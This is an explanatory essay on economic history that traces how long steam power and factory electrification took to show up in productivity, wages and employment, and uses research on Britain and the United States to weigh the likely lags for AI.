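# How long general purpose technologies take to show up in wages and employment

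## What a general purpose technology is, and the delays between invention and pay

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving for decades, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and information technology are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. These technologies have raised output and pay enormously over a century or two, but their effects over ten or twenty years have been much less consistent. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) put the lag between James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, and its main effect on British productivity at about 80 years. The equivalent lag for electricity in the United States was about 40 years. Pay and employment changed on different timetables, which economists still debate.

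The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual definition of a general purpose technology in 1995. Such a technology spreads to most sectors (pervasiveness), gets better over time, so that costs to its users keep falling (improvement), and makes new products and processes easier to invent (innovation spawning). Electricity has all three features. It lit streets and homes, drove factory machines and ran trams. Power stations became more efficient, and the price of electricity fell for decades. Inventors used it to create the radio, the electric furnace and the X-ray machine. By contrast, a better bread oven, an example from Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), makes bakers more productive but has little effect on the rest of the economy.

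Innovation spawning also causes delay, because much of the eventual gain comes from products and ways of working that nobody has devised when the technology first goes on sale. Kishtainy points out that steam meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant rebuilding production lines, and computers meant reorganizing offices.

### The stages of delay

Thomas Edison began selling electric current in New York in 1882, which can serve as the date of electricity's first usable product. A manufacturer who then installed electric lights had adopted electricity, but might have taken many more years to run most of the machines on it. Economists distinguish adoption from intensity of use, which is how much of an adopter's work uses the technology. Output per hour might have risen only after managers rearranged the factory floor. Whether workers then earned more, or the factory needed fewer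 of them, depended on prices, competition, bargaining power and what other jobs were open to them.

Delays can occur at any of these steps, so it helps to divide the total into an adoption lag and an impact lag. The adoption lag runs from the first usable product until a given share of firms, workers or households use it. The lag to 10 percent can be decades shorter than the lag to 80 percent. The impact lag runs from adoption until a measurable change in productivity, wages or employment. When it is long, the usual reason is that firms need complementary investment in redesign, training, software and new processes before the technology pays off. Official statistics miss much of that investment, which can make productivity look worse than it is while firms are still building.

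Published "adoption lags" often measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, estimates these lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average is 41 years, with 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average of 45 years across 15 technologies. These estimates are good evidence that newer technologies cross borders faster, but they don't measure the time until half the firms or workers in a country use a technology, which can be much longer.

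Arrival lags also have little bearing on how intensively countries use a technology. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies at about 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. Among inventions made before 1990, this gap was wider for the later ones, even though their arrival lags were shorter. The gap seems to close for mobile networks launched since 1990, but those data count people within reach of a signal, which is closer to availability than to use.

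### Measures of output, pay and work

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that gets 200 loaves out of ten hours of work makes 20 an hour; if a new oven raises that to 25, its labor productivity has risen by 25 percent. Part of that gain is simply the oven, on which the baker spent money. Total factor productivity is the growth in output that remains after allowing for growth in labor and capital. Economists compute it as a residual:

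$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{output growth} - s_K \times \text{capital growth} - s_L \times \text{labor growth}$$

Here $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to capital and to labor. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) applies this method to Britain between 1830 and 1860, and also includes land. Output grew by 2.3 percent a year. Labor grew by 1.3 percent with a share of 0.6, which accounts for 0.78 points of that growth. Capital grew by 2.9 percent with a share of 0.3, which accounts for 0.87 points. Land adds 0.01, and the remaining 0.64 points are total factor productivity growth. A residual like this includes the effects of better technology and better organization, as well as any errors in the other numbers.

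The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, 60 percent if they receive 60 cents of each dollar. It has a simple relation to pay and productivity. Write $w$ for the money wage, $p$ for the price of output, $L$ for labor and $Y$ for real output. Then

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

which is the real wage divided by labor productivity. When the real wage grows more slowly than productivity, the labor share falls, provided that the same price index $p$ goes into both. That proviso turns out to matter a lot for the British case below.

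The most widely used explanation for why pay lags behind new technology is the task framework in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, each performed by people or by capital (machines and software). Displacement is the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did, as when the power loom took over weaving. Reinstatement is the rise in demand for labor when a technology creates new tasks for people, as the telephone did for switchboard operators. In this model, automation always lowers the labor share of the value an industry adds, but it may or may not lower total demand for labor, because cheaper production also lets the economy expand. New tasks always raise both. If machines take over old tasks in one decade and new tasks appear two decades later, pay can therefore stagnate in between, even if productivity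 grows normally.

In research on AI, exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's or industry's work the technology could do or change. Translators have high exposure to language models, while roofers have low exposure. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews these measures and notes that they cover whether automating a task is feasible, but not the economic, legal and social factors that affect how likely it is and how fast it would happen. Pay in a highly exposed occupation could rise or fall.

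A relative estimate is a measured gap between more and less affected groups. If pay grows by 1 percent a year in exposed occupations and by 3 percent in the others, the technology might have reduced exposed workers' pay growth by two points. Or it might have had no effect on their pay and raised everyone else's pay growth by two points, say by making the goods and services those people work with cheaper. Both cases produce the same gap, so a relative estimate does not by itself give the effect on the whole economy.

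### A slow national gain from an instant one

In an invented example, a new tool makes workers 20 percent more productive from the first day they use it. Adopters and non-adopters are otherwise alike, and the tool has no effect on people who don't use it. At the start 5 percent of workers have it, and thirty years later 80 percent do. The national gain in productivity is the share of adopters times 20 percent, so it rises from 1 percent to 16 percent.

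The years in between depend on the path of adoption. Economists since Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, have usually found that the share of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts come in. One explanation is that firms differ in size and skills, so the purchase becomes worthwhile for them at different dates. Another is that people learn about the technology from those who already have it. A standard formula for the curve is

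$$\text{share}_t = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

where $c$ is the eventual ceiling, $b$ sets the speed and $a$ sets the starting point. With a ceiling of 100 percent and the two endpoints above, the invented economy looks like this:

| Year | Share of workers using the tool | National productivity gain so far | Growth added per year over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0% | |
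| 10 | 18% | 3.6% | 0.26 points |
| 20 | 49% | 9.7% | 0.57 points |
| 30 | 80% | 16.0% | 0.56 points |

In the first decade the tool adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. National productivity growth routinely swings by more than that from one year to the next, so a statistician looking only at the totals could easily miss the effect. Yet the impact lag is zero, because the tool affects each user as soon as they adopt it. The national effect can therefore take a long time to appear even when every adopter is affected immediately, and little change in national productivity is weak evidence against large gains among users.

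The reverse inference fails too. Suppose instead that everyone adopts the tool in the first year, gains 1 percent from it at first, and slowly learns to gain 16 percent. The national column of the table could be the same. Telling the two economies apart requires adoption surveys and data on individual firms or workers. The difference matters for forecasting, because a technology that spreads faster than its predecessors would shorten the delay in the first economy but not in the second.

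In real economies, early adopters are often the people with the most to gain, which would bring some of the national gain forward. But early versions of a technology are usually worse than later ones, which delays some of the gain.

A disaster in one occupation can also barely show up in national totals. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 200,000 of them in one occupation, and 120,000 of those lose their jobs within three years. The occupation shrinks by 60 percent. Even if none of those people ever worked again, national employment would be only 0.12 percent lower, and if it normally grows by 1 percent a year, the country would add that many jobs in about six weeks.

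Average earnings can hide losses among the workers a technology displaces, as they did with Britain's hand-loom weavers. Machine spinning first made yarn cheap, which raised demand for weavers and their pay. Then the power loom mechanized weaving itself. According to figures that Crafts collects, the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Their weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805 and was back to 75 pence by 1830. Between 1820 and 1850, as the number of weavers fell by more than 80 percent, average real earnings in the country rose by about a third.

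### Steam power and Engels' pause

The best-known case of pay trailing output across a whole economy is also British, and people often cite it as a warning about AI. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent. The worst stretch was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 percent a year and the real wage did not grow.

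Allen explains the two phases through saving. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which pushed the profit rate from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent by the middle of the 19th. Labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent to about half. In his model, property owners do most of the saving, so the higher profits funded more investment. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, around mid-century, wages began to rise in line with output.

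Crafts re-examined the question with better data on national output and prices, published after Allen wrote, and found a much smaller pause. Allen's own method should have given a 39 percent rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 percent and real earnings by 27.1 percent, so pay did trail output for several decades in the sense that matters for living standards.

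Who got the difference is harder to establish, and the answer depends mostly on the choice of price index. Allen had to adjust wages for the cost of living, meaning the prices of what workers bought, but calculating labor's share requires the prices of what workers made. Cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper fast, so wages measured against the price of output rose by 39.8 percent by 1840, almost as much as output per worker. By this measure, labor's share was 61.0 percent in 1770 and 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits took a bigger share while the landowners' share shrank. Crafts seems to have the stronger argument. Allen's 2009 series puts labor's share at 44.4 percent in 1860, well below every other estimate, and Allen's later work with a different source gives 56.6 percent for both 1798 and 1846.

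The wage data are less certain than either account suggests. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, looked at workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day-laborer worked, and concluded that earlier estimates understate incomes in the Industrial Revolution. In their series, real earnings rise by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, they rise by 46.5 percent and there is no pause, but both Allen and Crafts reject it. Slow wage growth also has an explanation unrelated to machines. Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that a surge in population was largely responsible, and that the same surge before industrialization would have been catastrophic for wages.

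Whatever the size of the pause, steam can't have caused much of it, because too little steam power was in use. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, steam engines in Britain supplied about as much power as water wheels did. The annual cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Engineers had to learn to build boilers that could withstand high pressure, which cut the coal needed for a given amount of work by more than half compared with Watt's design. The sectors that changed most were also small. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851.

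Crafts adds up what steam engines and railways contributed to the growth of labor productivity, counting both the extra capital and the falling cost of steam power:

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The method leaves out spillovers, such as the better factory layouts that steam made possible. Crafts argues that these also came mostly after 1850, so counting them would make the gains look even later.

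Between 1830 and 1860, when steam finally showed up in productivity, pay kept up, with real earnings growing by 1.01 percent a year and output per worker by 0.92 percent. This is a large part of why Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, holds that the First Industrial Revolution is not a template for a technology that does serious harm to workers' living standards. Steam is a good example of a very long wait for productivity gains, but not of a technology that raised output quickly while average pay stood still. Average pay can also hold up while particular trades are wiped out, as happened to the weavers.

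## Electric power in American factories, 1880 to 1930

The forty-year lag usually cited for electricity runs from 1882, when Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in New York, to the early 1920s, when output per hour in American factories began to grow more than twice as fast as in any of the previous four decades. The economic historian Paul David made the episode famous in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and a longer essay, *Computer and Dynamo*. In the essay, David wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics", an echo of the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers.

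Counting from 1882 probably overstates the lag, because Edison's first customers wanted electricity for lighting. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883, and the first reliable motors above one horsepower to 1885. Large-scale power from Niagara Falls came only in 1895. Measured from 1895, the lag is closer to 25 years.

Devine collects figures for American manufacturing, taking the productivity numbers from the economist John Kendrick. The last three columns are indexes, with 1879 equal to 100.

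| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machines | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 | 142 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 | 184 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 256 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | 320 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 305 |

Electric motors supplied almost none of the power in American factories in 1889 and more than half in 1919, but output per hour grew more slowly in each of those three decades than it had in the 1880s. It then rose 72 percent over the next ten years. Most of the explanation lies in how factory owners used the motors, which the motors' share of power doesn't show.

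### From shafts to motors

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines and up through holes in the ceiling to the next floor. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts and belts all turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

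The first electric factories replaced only the engine and kept the rest of the system. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, motors in the basement turned the old shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. This suited a mill that could get cheap power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each on a short shaft with its own motor, which engineers called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A manager could run one shop overtime without turning every shaft in the plant, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Shops could also face in any direction, so a firm could construct a building with several wings.

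Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy for driving machines made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost. If electricity had only been a cheaper way to turn shafts, it would have had little effect on national productivity.

Unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, removed the shafts altogether. If a metal part needed drilling, then milling, then drilling again, workers in a shaft-driven shop might have to carry it back and forth between a row of drills and a row of milling machines. With unit drive the manager could put a drill, a milling machine and a second drill next to each other. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and floors no longer had to be stacked close to an engine, so firms could build lighter, single-story plants laid out in the order of the work. Cranes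 could travel through the space that belts had occupied. A broken motor stopped only one machine, and the plant could keep running while builders added a department. Machines also ran at steadier speeds, because there were fewer belts to slip.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineer at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from technical meetings, where enthusiasts were probably overrepresented, so the typical gain may have been much smaller. Even a 5 percent gain, though, would have been worth several times the saving on coal.

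Nobody collected statistics on how many factories used unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that it became the predominant form of electric drive only after World War I. The horsepower data fit this. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load. Horsepower per unit of capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919 and then rose 36 percent by 1929. So electricity's intensity of use kept rising long after adoption, which a count of electrified factories would not show.

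### Why factories waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the slow adoption to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory spends $100 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes, while a new electric one would spend $90, plus $15 a unit to pay for the building and equipment. The owner of the old factory keeps it, because the money spent on it is gone either way and $100 is less than $105. A firm that needs a new factory anyway compares $105 with $100 plus the cost of a new steam plant, and chooses electric. Factories designed for electric power therefore spread only as fast as firms build new ones. In the meantime, many owners added motors to their existing equipment, which limited what the motors could do. The investment boom of the 1920s then produced many new factories in a short time.

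Power was also expensive. Utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper per unit of electricity, and alternating current let them serve customers far away. According to David and Wright, politics also mattered, because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919, 57 percent ran on purchased power. Purchased power made electric drive available to small firms that couldn't afford a power plant, many of which had been renting shaft power along with floor space in larger buildings.

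Machines also had to change, because toolmakers had always built lathes and presses for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers adapted 30 percent of their product lines to unit drive, but a 1928 textbook still described only a "trend" toward building the motor into the machine. The cheap, simple alternating-current motor ran at a nearly fixed speed, so it was unsuitable for many jobs until factories began using more specialized machines that didn't need a wide range of speeds.

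Finally, it took time to learn which arrangement was best. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install because it needed more motor capacity, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. Some utilities tried to speed up the change. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

The costs of reorganizing factories are a clear case of complementary investment and help explain why productivity did not rise in step with the adoption of electricity. But we can't tell from these costs how large the eventual gains were, or how much of them to credit to electricity.

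### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before World War I ended. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. To check that the jump didn't come from wartime or postwar swings in demand, David and Wright fitted trends to annual data on output per hour. Output per hour grew at a trend rate of 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929.

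The surge in productivity growth in the 1920s was spread across most industries. It looks like what the economist Arnold Harberger called yeast, which raises everything together, rather than mushrooms, which pop up in unrelated places. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The amount of capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, which is evidence against the idea that firms were simply adding machinery. It also fell more in industries that electrified more.

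This is about what one would expect if electricity let firms get more out of their buildings and machines. One would also expect it from other changes that reached most industries at the same time, such as Henry Ford's assembly-line methods, which spread quickly in the 1920s because Ford was open about how they worked. David and Wright treat these methods as a subsidiary part of electrification, to keep their account short and unified. They also point out that the assembly line worked better when power came through wires rather than shafts, and that Ford's Highland Park plant used group and unit drive.

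Total hours worked in American manufacturing stopped growing in the 1920s, the decade when the productivity gains from electrification finally appeared. Output rose 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours fell 5 percent. In each of the three previous decades, hours had grown by at least a quarter. These figures measure hours rather than jobs, and they can't separate electricity's effect from those of shorter weeks or the high level of activity in 1919.

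### Why wages rose

Real hourly pay in industry rose by 50 to 70 percent between about 1910 and the early 1920s, according to David and Wright. Output per hour in manufacturing rose only 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, so much of the wage increase came before the productivity surge and cannot simply be credited to electricity. The order was the reverse of that in Engels' pause, when output per worker rose first and pay followed.

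David and Wright attribute the wage rise mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and Congress then restricted it with new laws in the early 1920s. Employers who could no longer count on a steady supply of new workers had to pay more, and would have had to even without electric motors. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a revised version of the essay, they argue that the effect of a new technology typically depends on coincidences of this kind.

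Immigration can't fully explain the jump in American wages, because real hourly wages also jumped in Britain and many other countries between 1913 and 1924. The immediate cause there was the inflation of 1915 to 1920 and the fall in prices that followed. Under either explanation, electricity played a small role in the initial wage jump.

Higher wages may also have raised productivity. Expensive labor gave firms a reason to reorganize, hire more carefully and keep the workers they had. Turnover fell and hiring standards rose. Electrification probably strengthened this incentive, because materials moved quickly between machines and one unreliable worker could hold up everyone else. David and Wright find that industries where capital productivity grew faster in the 1920s also tended to have faster growth in labor productivity, which is hard to explain if firms were simply replacing workers with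 machines. But if high wages and electric power each increased the other's effect on productivity, national data may not be enough to separate their contributions.

Output per hour in 1929 was 93 percent above its 1909 level, and electricity's contribution to that growth might still have helped firms sustain the higher wages. This is a weaker claim than that electricity raised wages, and it is hard to test without comparing places or firms that electrified at different times. Researchers who made such comparisons have found much faster gains.

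### Britain adopted faster and gained less

Britain is a useful check because it had the same technology and a similar jump in wages but no comparable surge. Its electricity supply was fragmented among many small companies until late. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Britain then caught up fast, because it could copy a developed system without repeating the experiments. By the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British factories as in American ones. Japan did something similar, and its factories electrified at roughly the American pace from the mid-1920s.

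Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1873 to 1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group, as it did in most American ones. These parallels are decent evidence that electrification had real effects across industries. But the American rate in the 1920s was more than 5 percent, so Britain gained much less even though the technology spread quickly there.

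David and Wright point to schooling and management. American high schools were turning out workers who could read, calculate and learn a succession of new routines, while Britain's apprenticeship system was in decline and nothing had replaced it. American firms also had long experience of adapting to high wages. Other differences complicate the comparison. In the 1920s Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, and much of the later British period fell in a worldwide depression. The comparison therefore supports the claim that fast diffusion doesn't guarantee fast productivity growth more strongly than it supports any particular explanation of the gap.

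### How much of the surge was electricity

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) made the most direct attempt to measure electricity's share of productivity growth, in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They re-estimated American productivity for 38 sectors, with better allowance for the rising education of the workforce. They estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy grew 1.63 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Manufacturing supplied roughly three quarters of that growth, though it was only about a quarter of the economy.

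Bakker and colleagues count two contributions from electricity. Productivity growth within the electrical industries themselves adds 0.07 percentage points a year. The second contribution is spillovers, meaning gains that electricity brought to other manufacturers beyond the return on the equipment they bought. Industries in which electric motor power per hour of labor grew faster also had a larger acceleration in productivity growth, which implies that spillovers add another 0.16 points. Together the two contributions make 0.23 points out of 1.63, or about 14 percent.

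The newer estimate of spillovers is much smaller than the usual account suggests. An earlier regression of the same type by David found larger spillovers, but it used fewer industries and older productivity data, so the newer estimate seems better.

However, there are reasons to think that 14 percent is on the low side:

- The regression compares industries with each other, so it picks up only the gains that varied with the growth of motors. If cheap power and better factory layouts helped every industry by a similar amount, the comparison would miss that part entirely. Growth like yeast is exactly the kind that this method has trouble attributing to anything.
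- The estimate covers total factor productivity only, so it leaves out the extra output that came from giving workers more electrical equipment.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because well-run firms in growing industries probably bought more motors and would have improved faster anyway. In that case, some of the 0.16 points isn't due to electricity. Bakker and colleagues warn that there is no agreed method for measuring spillovers and that readers should treat the result with caution.

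Electricity probably contributed more than 14 percent of the 1920s gains, but not most of them. David and Wright would probably not object much to the second point, since they describe a combination of new technology, a new labor market and good conditions for investment. There is little quantitative support for the stronger claim that the surge was simply the delayed effect of the dynamo.

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that productivity in the economy as a whole grew faster from 1929 to 1941 than in the 1920s, despite the Depression. Kendrick had reached the opposite conclusion by ending the comparison in 1937, when unemployment was still very high. Using Kendrick's data but ending in 1941, Field gets 2.27 percent a year, against 2 percent for the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues dispute Field's claim that this was the fastest growth of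 the century, but they also estimate faster growth from 1929 to 1941, at 1.86 percent a year, than in the 1920s.

Manufacturing had slowed by the 1930s, so the forty-year lag describes factories better than the whole economy. The later gains don't look like a second wave of factory electrification, since Bakker and colleagues find no reliable link in the 1930s between an industry's growth in electric motors and its acceleration in productivity. Wholesale and retail trade alone supplied about 27 percent of the period's growth, helped by better transport and communications and by larger stores.

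## Wages and jobs in the places electricity reached, 1890 to 1940

National figures for the early 20th century average together places that had cheap electric power and places that had none. In 1910, about 36 percent of American counties had a central power station or a high-voltage line nearby, and by 1940 about 74 percent did, according to Benetti (2026), in *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*. In New England the share was already above 95 percent in 1910. In the region from Minnesota to Kansas, nearly 60 percent of counties still had neither a station nor a line nearby in 1940.

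Economists have used the uneven spread of electricity to compare places that got it early with places that got it late. The delays they measure are much shorter than the forty years usually cited, and some are under ten years. But the effects on workers varied a lot, depending on the size of their firm and whether they already held a job that a machine took over.

### Factories near hydropower

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) provides the most detailed local evidence on factories. It uses census data for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas, which made up between a third and half of American manufacturing for most of the period from 1890 to 1940.

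Their method relies on two differences. Some industries needed far more power than others: flour mills, paper makers and ironworks used a lot of horsepower per dollar of output in 1890, while makers of clothing, fur goods and artificial flowers used little. And some counties were close to hydroelectric plants, which made electricity much more cheaply than steam-driven stations but could not send it far at a reasonable cost. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from an early hydroelectric plant paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the average price. A flour mill near a hydroelectric plant therefore had the most to gain from electricity. For each census year $t$, Fiszbein and colleagues estimate

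$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t \,(HP_i \times Near_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

Here $\Delta \log y_{ict}$ is the growth since 1890 in output per worker in industry $i$ and county $c$. $HP_i$ is the industry's power use per dollar of output in 1890, in logarithms, and $Near_c$ is 1 if the county lies within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant on a 1912 census map, and 0 otherwise. The two $\theta$ terms remove anything that affected an industry in every county or a county in every industry, and $\varepsilon_{ict}$ is the error. An invented example shows what $\gamma_t$ captures:

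| Growth in output per worker | Flour milling | Clothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near hydropower | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Far from hydropower | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the gaps, or 10 points. The estimate wouldn't change if flour milling was improving everywhere, or if counties with hydropower had better harbors.

The method would still go wrong if companies built hydroelectric plants where power-hungry industries were about to grow anyway. Fiszbein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because early power stations often sold most of their current for street lighting and trams. They also find no clear advantage for power-hungry industries in these counties in 1880, before the plants existed. They chose the 70 km cutoff based on electricity prices and use, and the productivity advantage in 1920 disappeared at about the same distance, which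 is also reassuring.

The productivity advantage near hydropower was about 4 percent by 1900 and 10 or 11 percent by 1920, and stayed near that level until 1940. These figures compare an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th.

The 1920 estimate is much more reliable than the 1900 one. In the version that yields the 4 percent figure, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. The 1912 map may also include plants not yet built in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues instead use the 44 hydroelectric stations listed in the 1900 census, the gain in 1900 vanishes, and a reliable gain appears only in 1920. They consider the 1900 list the lower-quality source, and the early gain does appear in a smaller sample of industries and counties with data for every census. Still, the average industry had only 0.07 electric horsepower per worker in 1900, against 0.5 in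 1910, so there was little electric power to produce a gain. A local delay of one or two decades seems better supported than the immediate effect they describe.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that 1 percent more electric horsepower per dollar of output was associated with 1.5 percent higher output per worker. This can't hold as a general rule, because electric horsepower per worker rose about a hundredfold between 1890 and 1910, while output per worker rose far less. Perhaps horsepower is a poor measure of how much electricity firms used, or cheap hydropower gave these industries some other advantage.

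### Capital, skills and pay

By 1910, industries that used a lot of power in counties near hydropower had more capital per worker than one would otherwise expect. They also employed workers in a greater variety of occupations and, among firms that had been large in 1890, a smaller share of mid-skill workers. Electricity therefore probably did more than make power cheaper, since factories could have responded to cheaper power alone with the same machines and the same mix of workers.

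Most of the shift in skills was from craftsmen to less skilled production workers. Electrification had little effect on the overall share of high-skill workers, although the share of professional and technical staff, such as engineers, rose after 1930. Fiszbein and colleagues see a resemblance to the recent loss of middle-skill jobs in rich countries. The timing of these changes also matters for the debate about delays, since they involve the kind of reorganization that supposedly took forty years.

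Electricity also seems to have lowered the labor share, at least at first. The estimates are negative in every census year from 1900 to 1930, but only the 1910 estimate is statistically significant. (The paper's text gives the date as 1920, but its results table shows 1910.) Nationally, the labor share was rising in the early 20th century, so whatever pushed it up, such as the wage jump that followed the end of mass immigration, outweighed any such effect from electricity.

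Pay can rise while the labor share falls if productivity rises faster than pay. The main estimates don't include pay per worker, but its change can be roughly calculated from the changes in productivity and the labor share. In the 1920 estimates that make no adjustment for 1890 starting points, the labor share fell by about a third as much as productivity rose, which would mean pay rose by about two thirds as much as productivity. In 1910 the labor share fell by more than productivity rose, which implies slightly lower pay. The labor share estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on either result, but they are consistent with workers getting little at first and more later.

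### Where electricity created jobs

On average, employment in the affected industries probably grew, but output grew faster. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new jobs paid less on net. The evidence for job growth is weaker when they don't adjust for conditions in 1890.

The average also hides a large difference between small and large firms. Fiszbein and colleagues split the sample by the average size of firms in each industry and county in 1890:

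- Where firms were small, output and employment both grew strongly, and output per worker did not rise measurably until 1930.
- Where firms were large, output per worker was already rising by 1900, while employment fell between 1890 and 1900 and was no higher in 1920 than one would otherwise expect. The loss of mid-skill jobs also happened mainly in these places.

The difference in job growth is statistically insignificant in 1910 and 1940, but it is large in the years when it appears. It means that the early productivity gains and most of the new jobs were in different places.

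Fiszbein and colleagues explain this by market power. When power gets cheaper, a miller with many competitors has to cut prices, so customers buy more flour and the mill hires more people. A firm with few competitors can keep its prices unchanged and take the saving as profit. This may be why other research found that electrification strongly reduced employment in cement, one of the most concentrated American industries.

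This explanation means that some of the measured productivity gain at large firms could be profit. The census recorded the value of what factories sold but not the quantity, so Fiszbein and colleagues measure productivity as sales minus the cost of materials, per worker. This measure rises when a firm raises its profit margin, even if each worker makes as many goods as before. Firm size is also only a stand-in for market power, although a different measure, based on shipping costs and how regionally concentrated each industry was, gives similar results.

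### Fast local effects and slow national ones

Fiszbein and colleagues reproduce the long national delay in their own data when they ignore location. If they compare power-intensive industries with others across the country, a productivity gain appears only in 1930, 20 or 30 years later than in their local comparison. They argue that factories near hydropower gained early, while most others had to wait for cheap electricity because sending it long distances was still expensive. On this view, access to the technology was the main obstacle, and the need to reorganize factories mattered less than David and others have argued.

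They support this with evidence that the know-how arrived early. By 1895, a tenth of American manufacturing patents mentioned electricity. The Government Printing Office switched to electric power that year, and much of the printing industry soon followed. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, began running on hydroelectric power in 1894 because the riverbank was too steep for the mill to use the water directly. General Electric designed the mill's motors, which were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before. Trade journals were more likely to publicize successes like these than failures, though.

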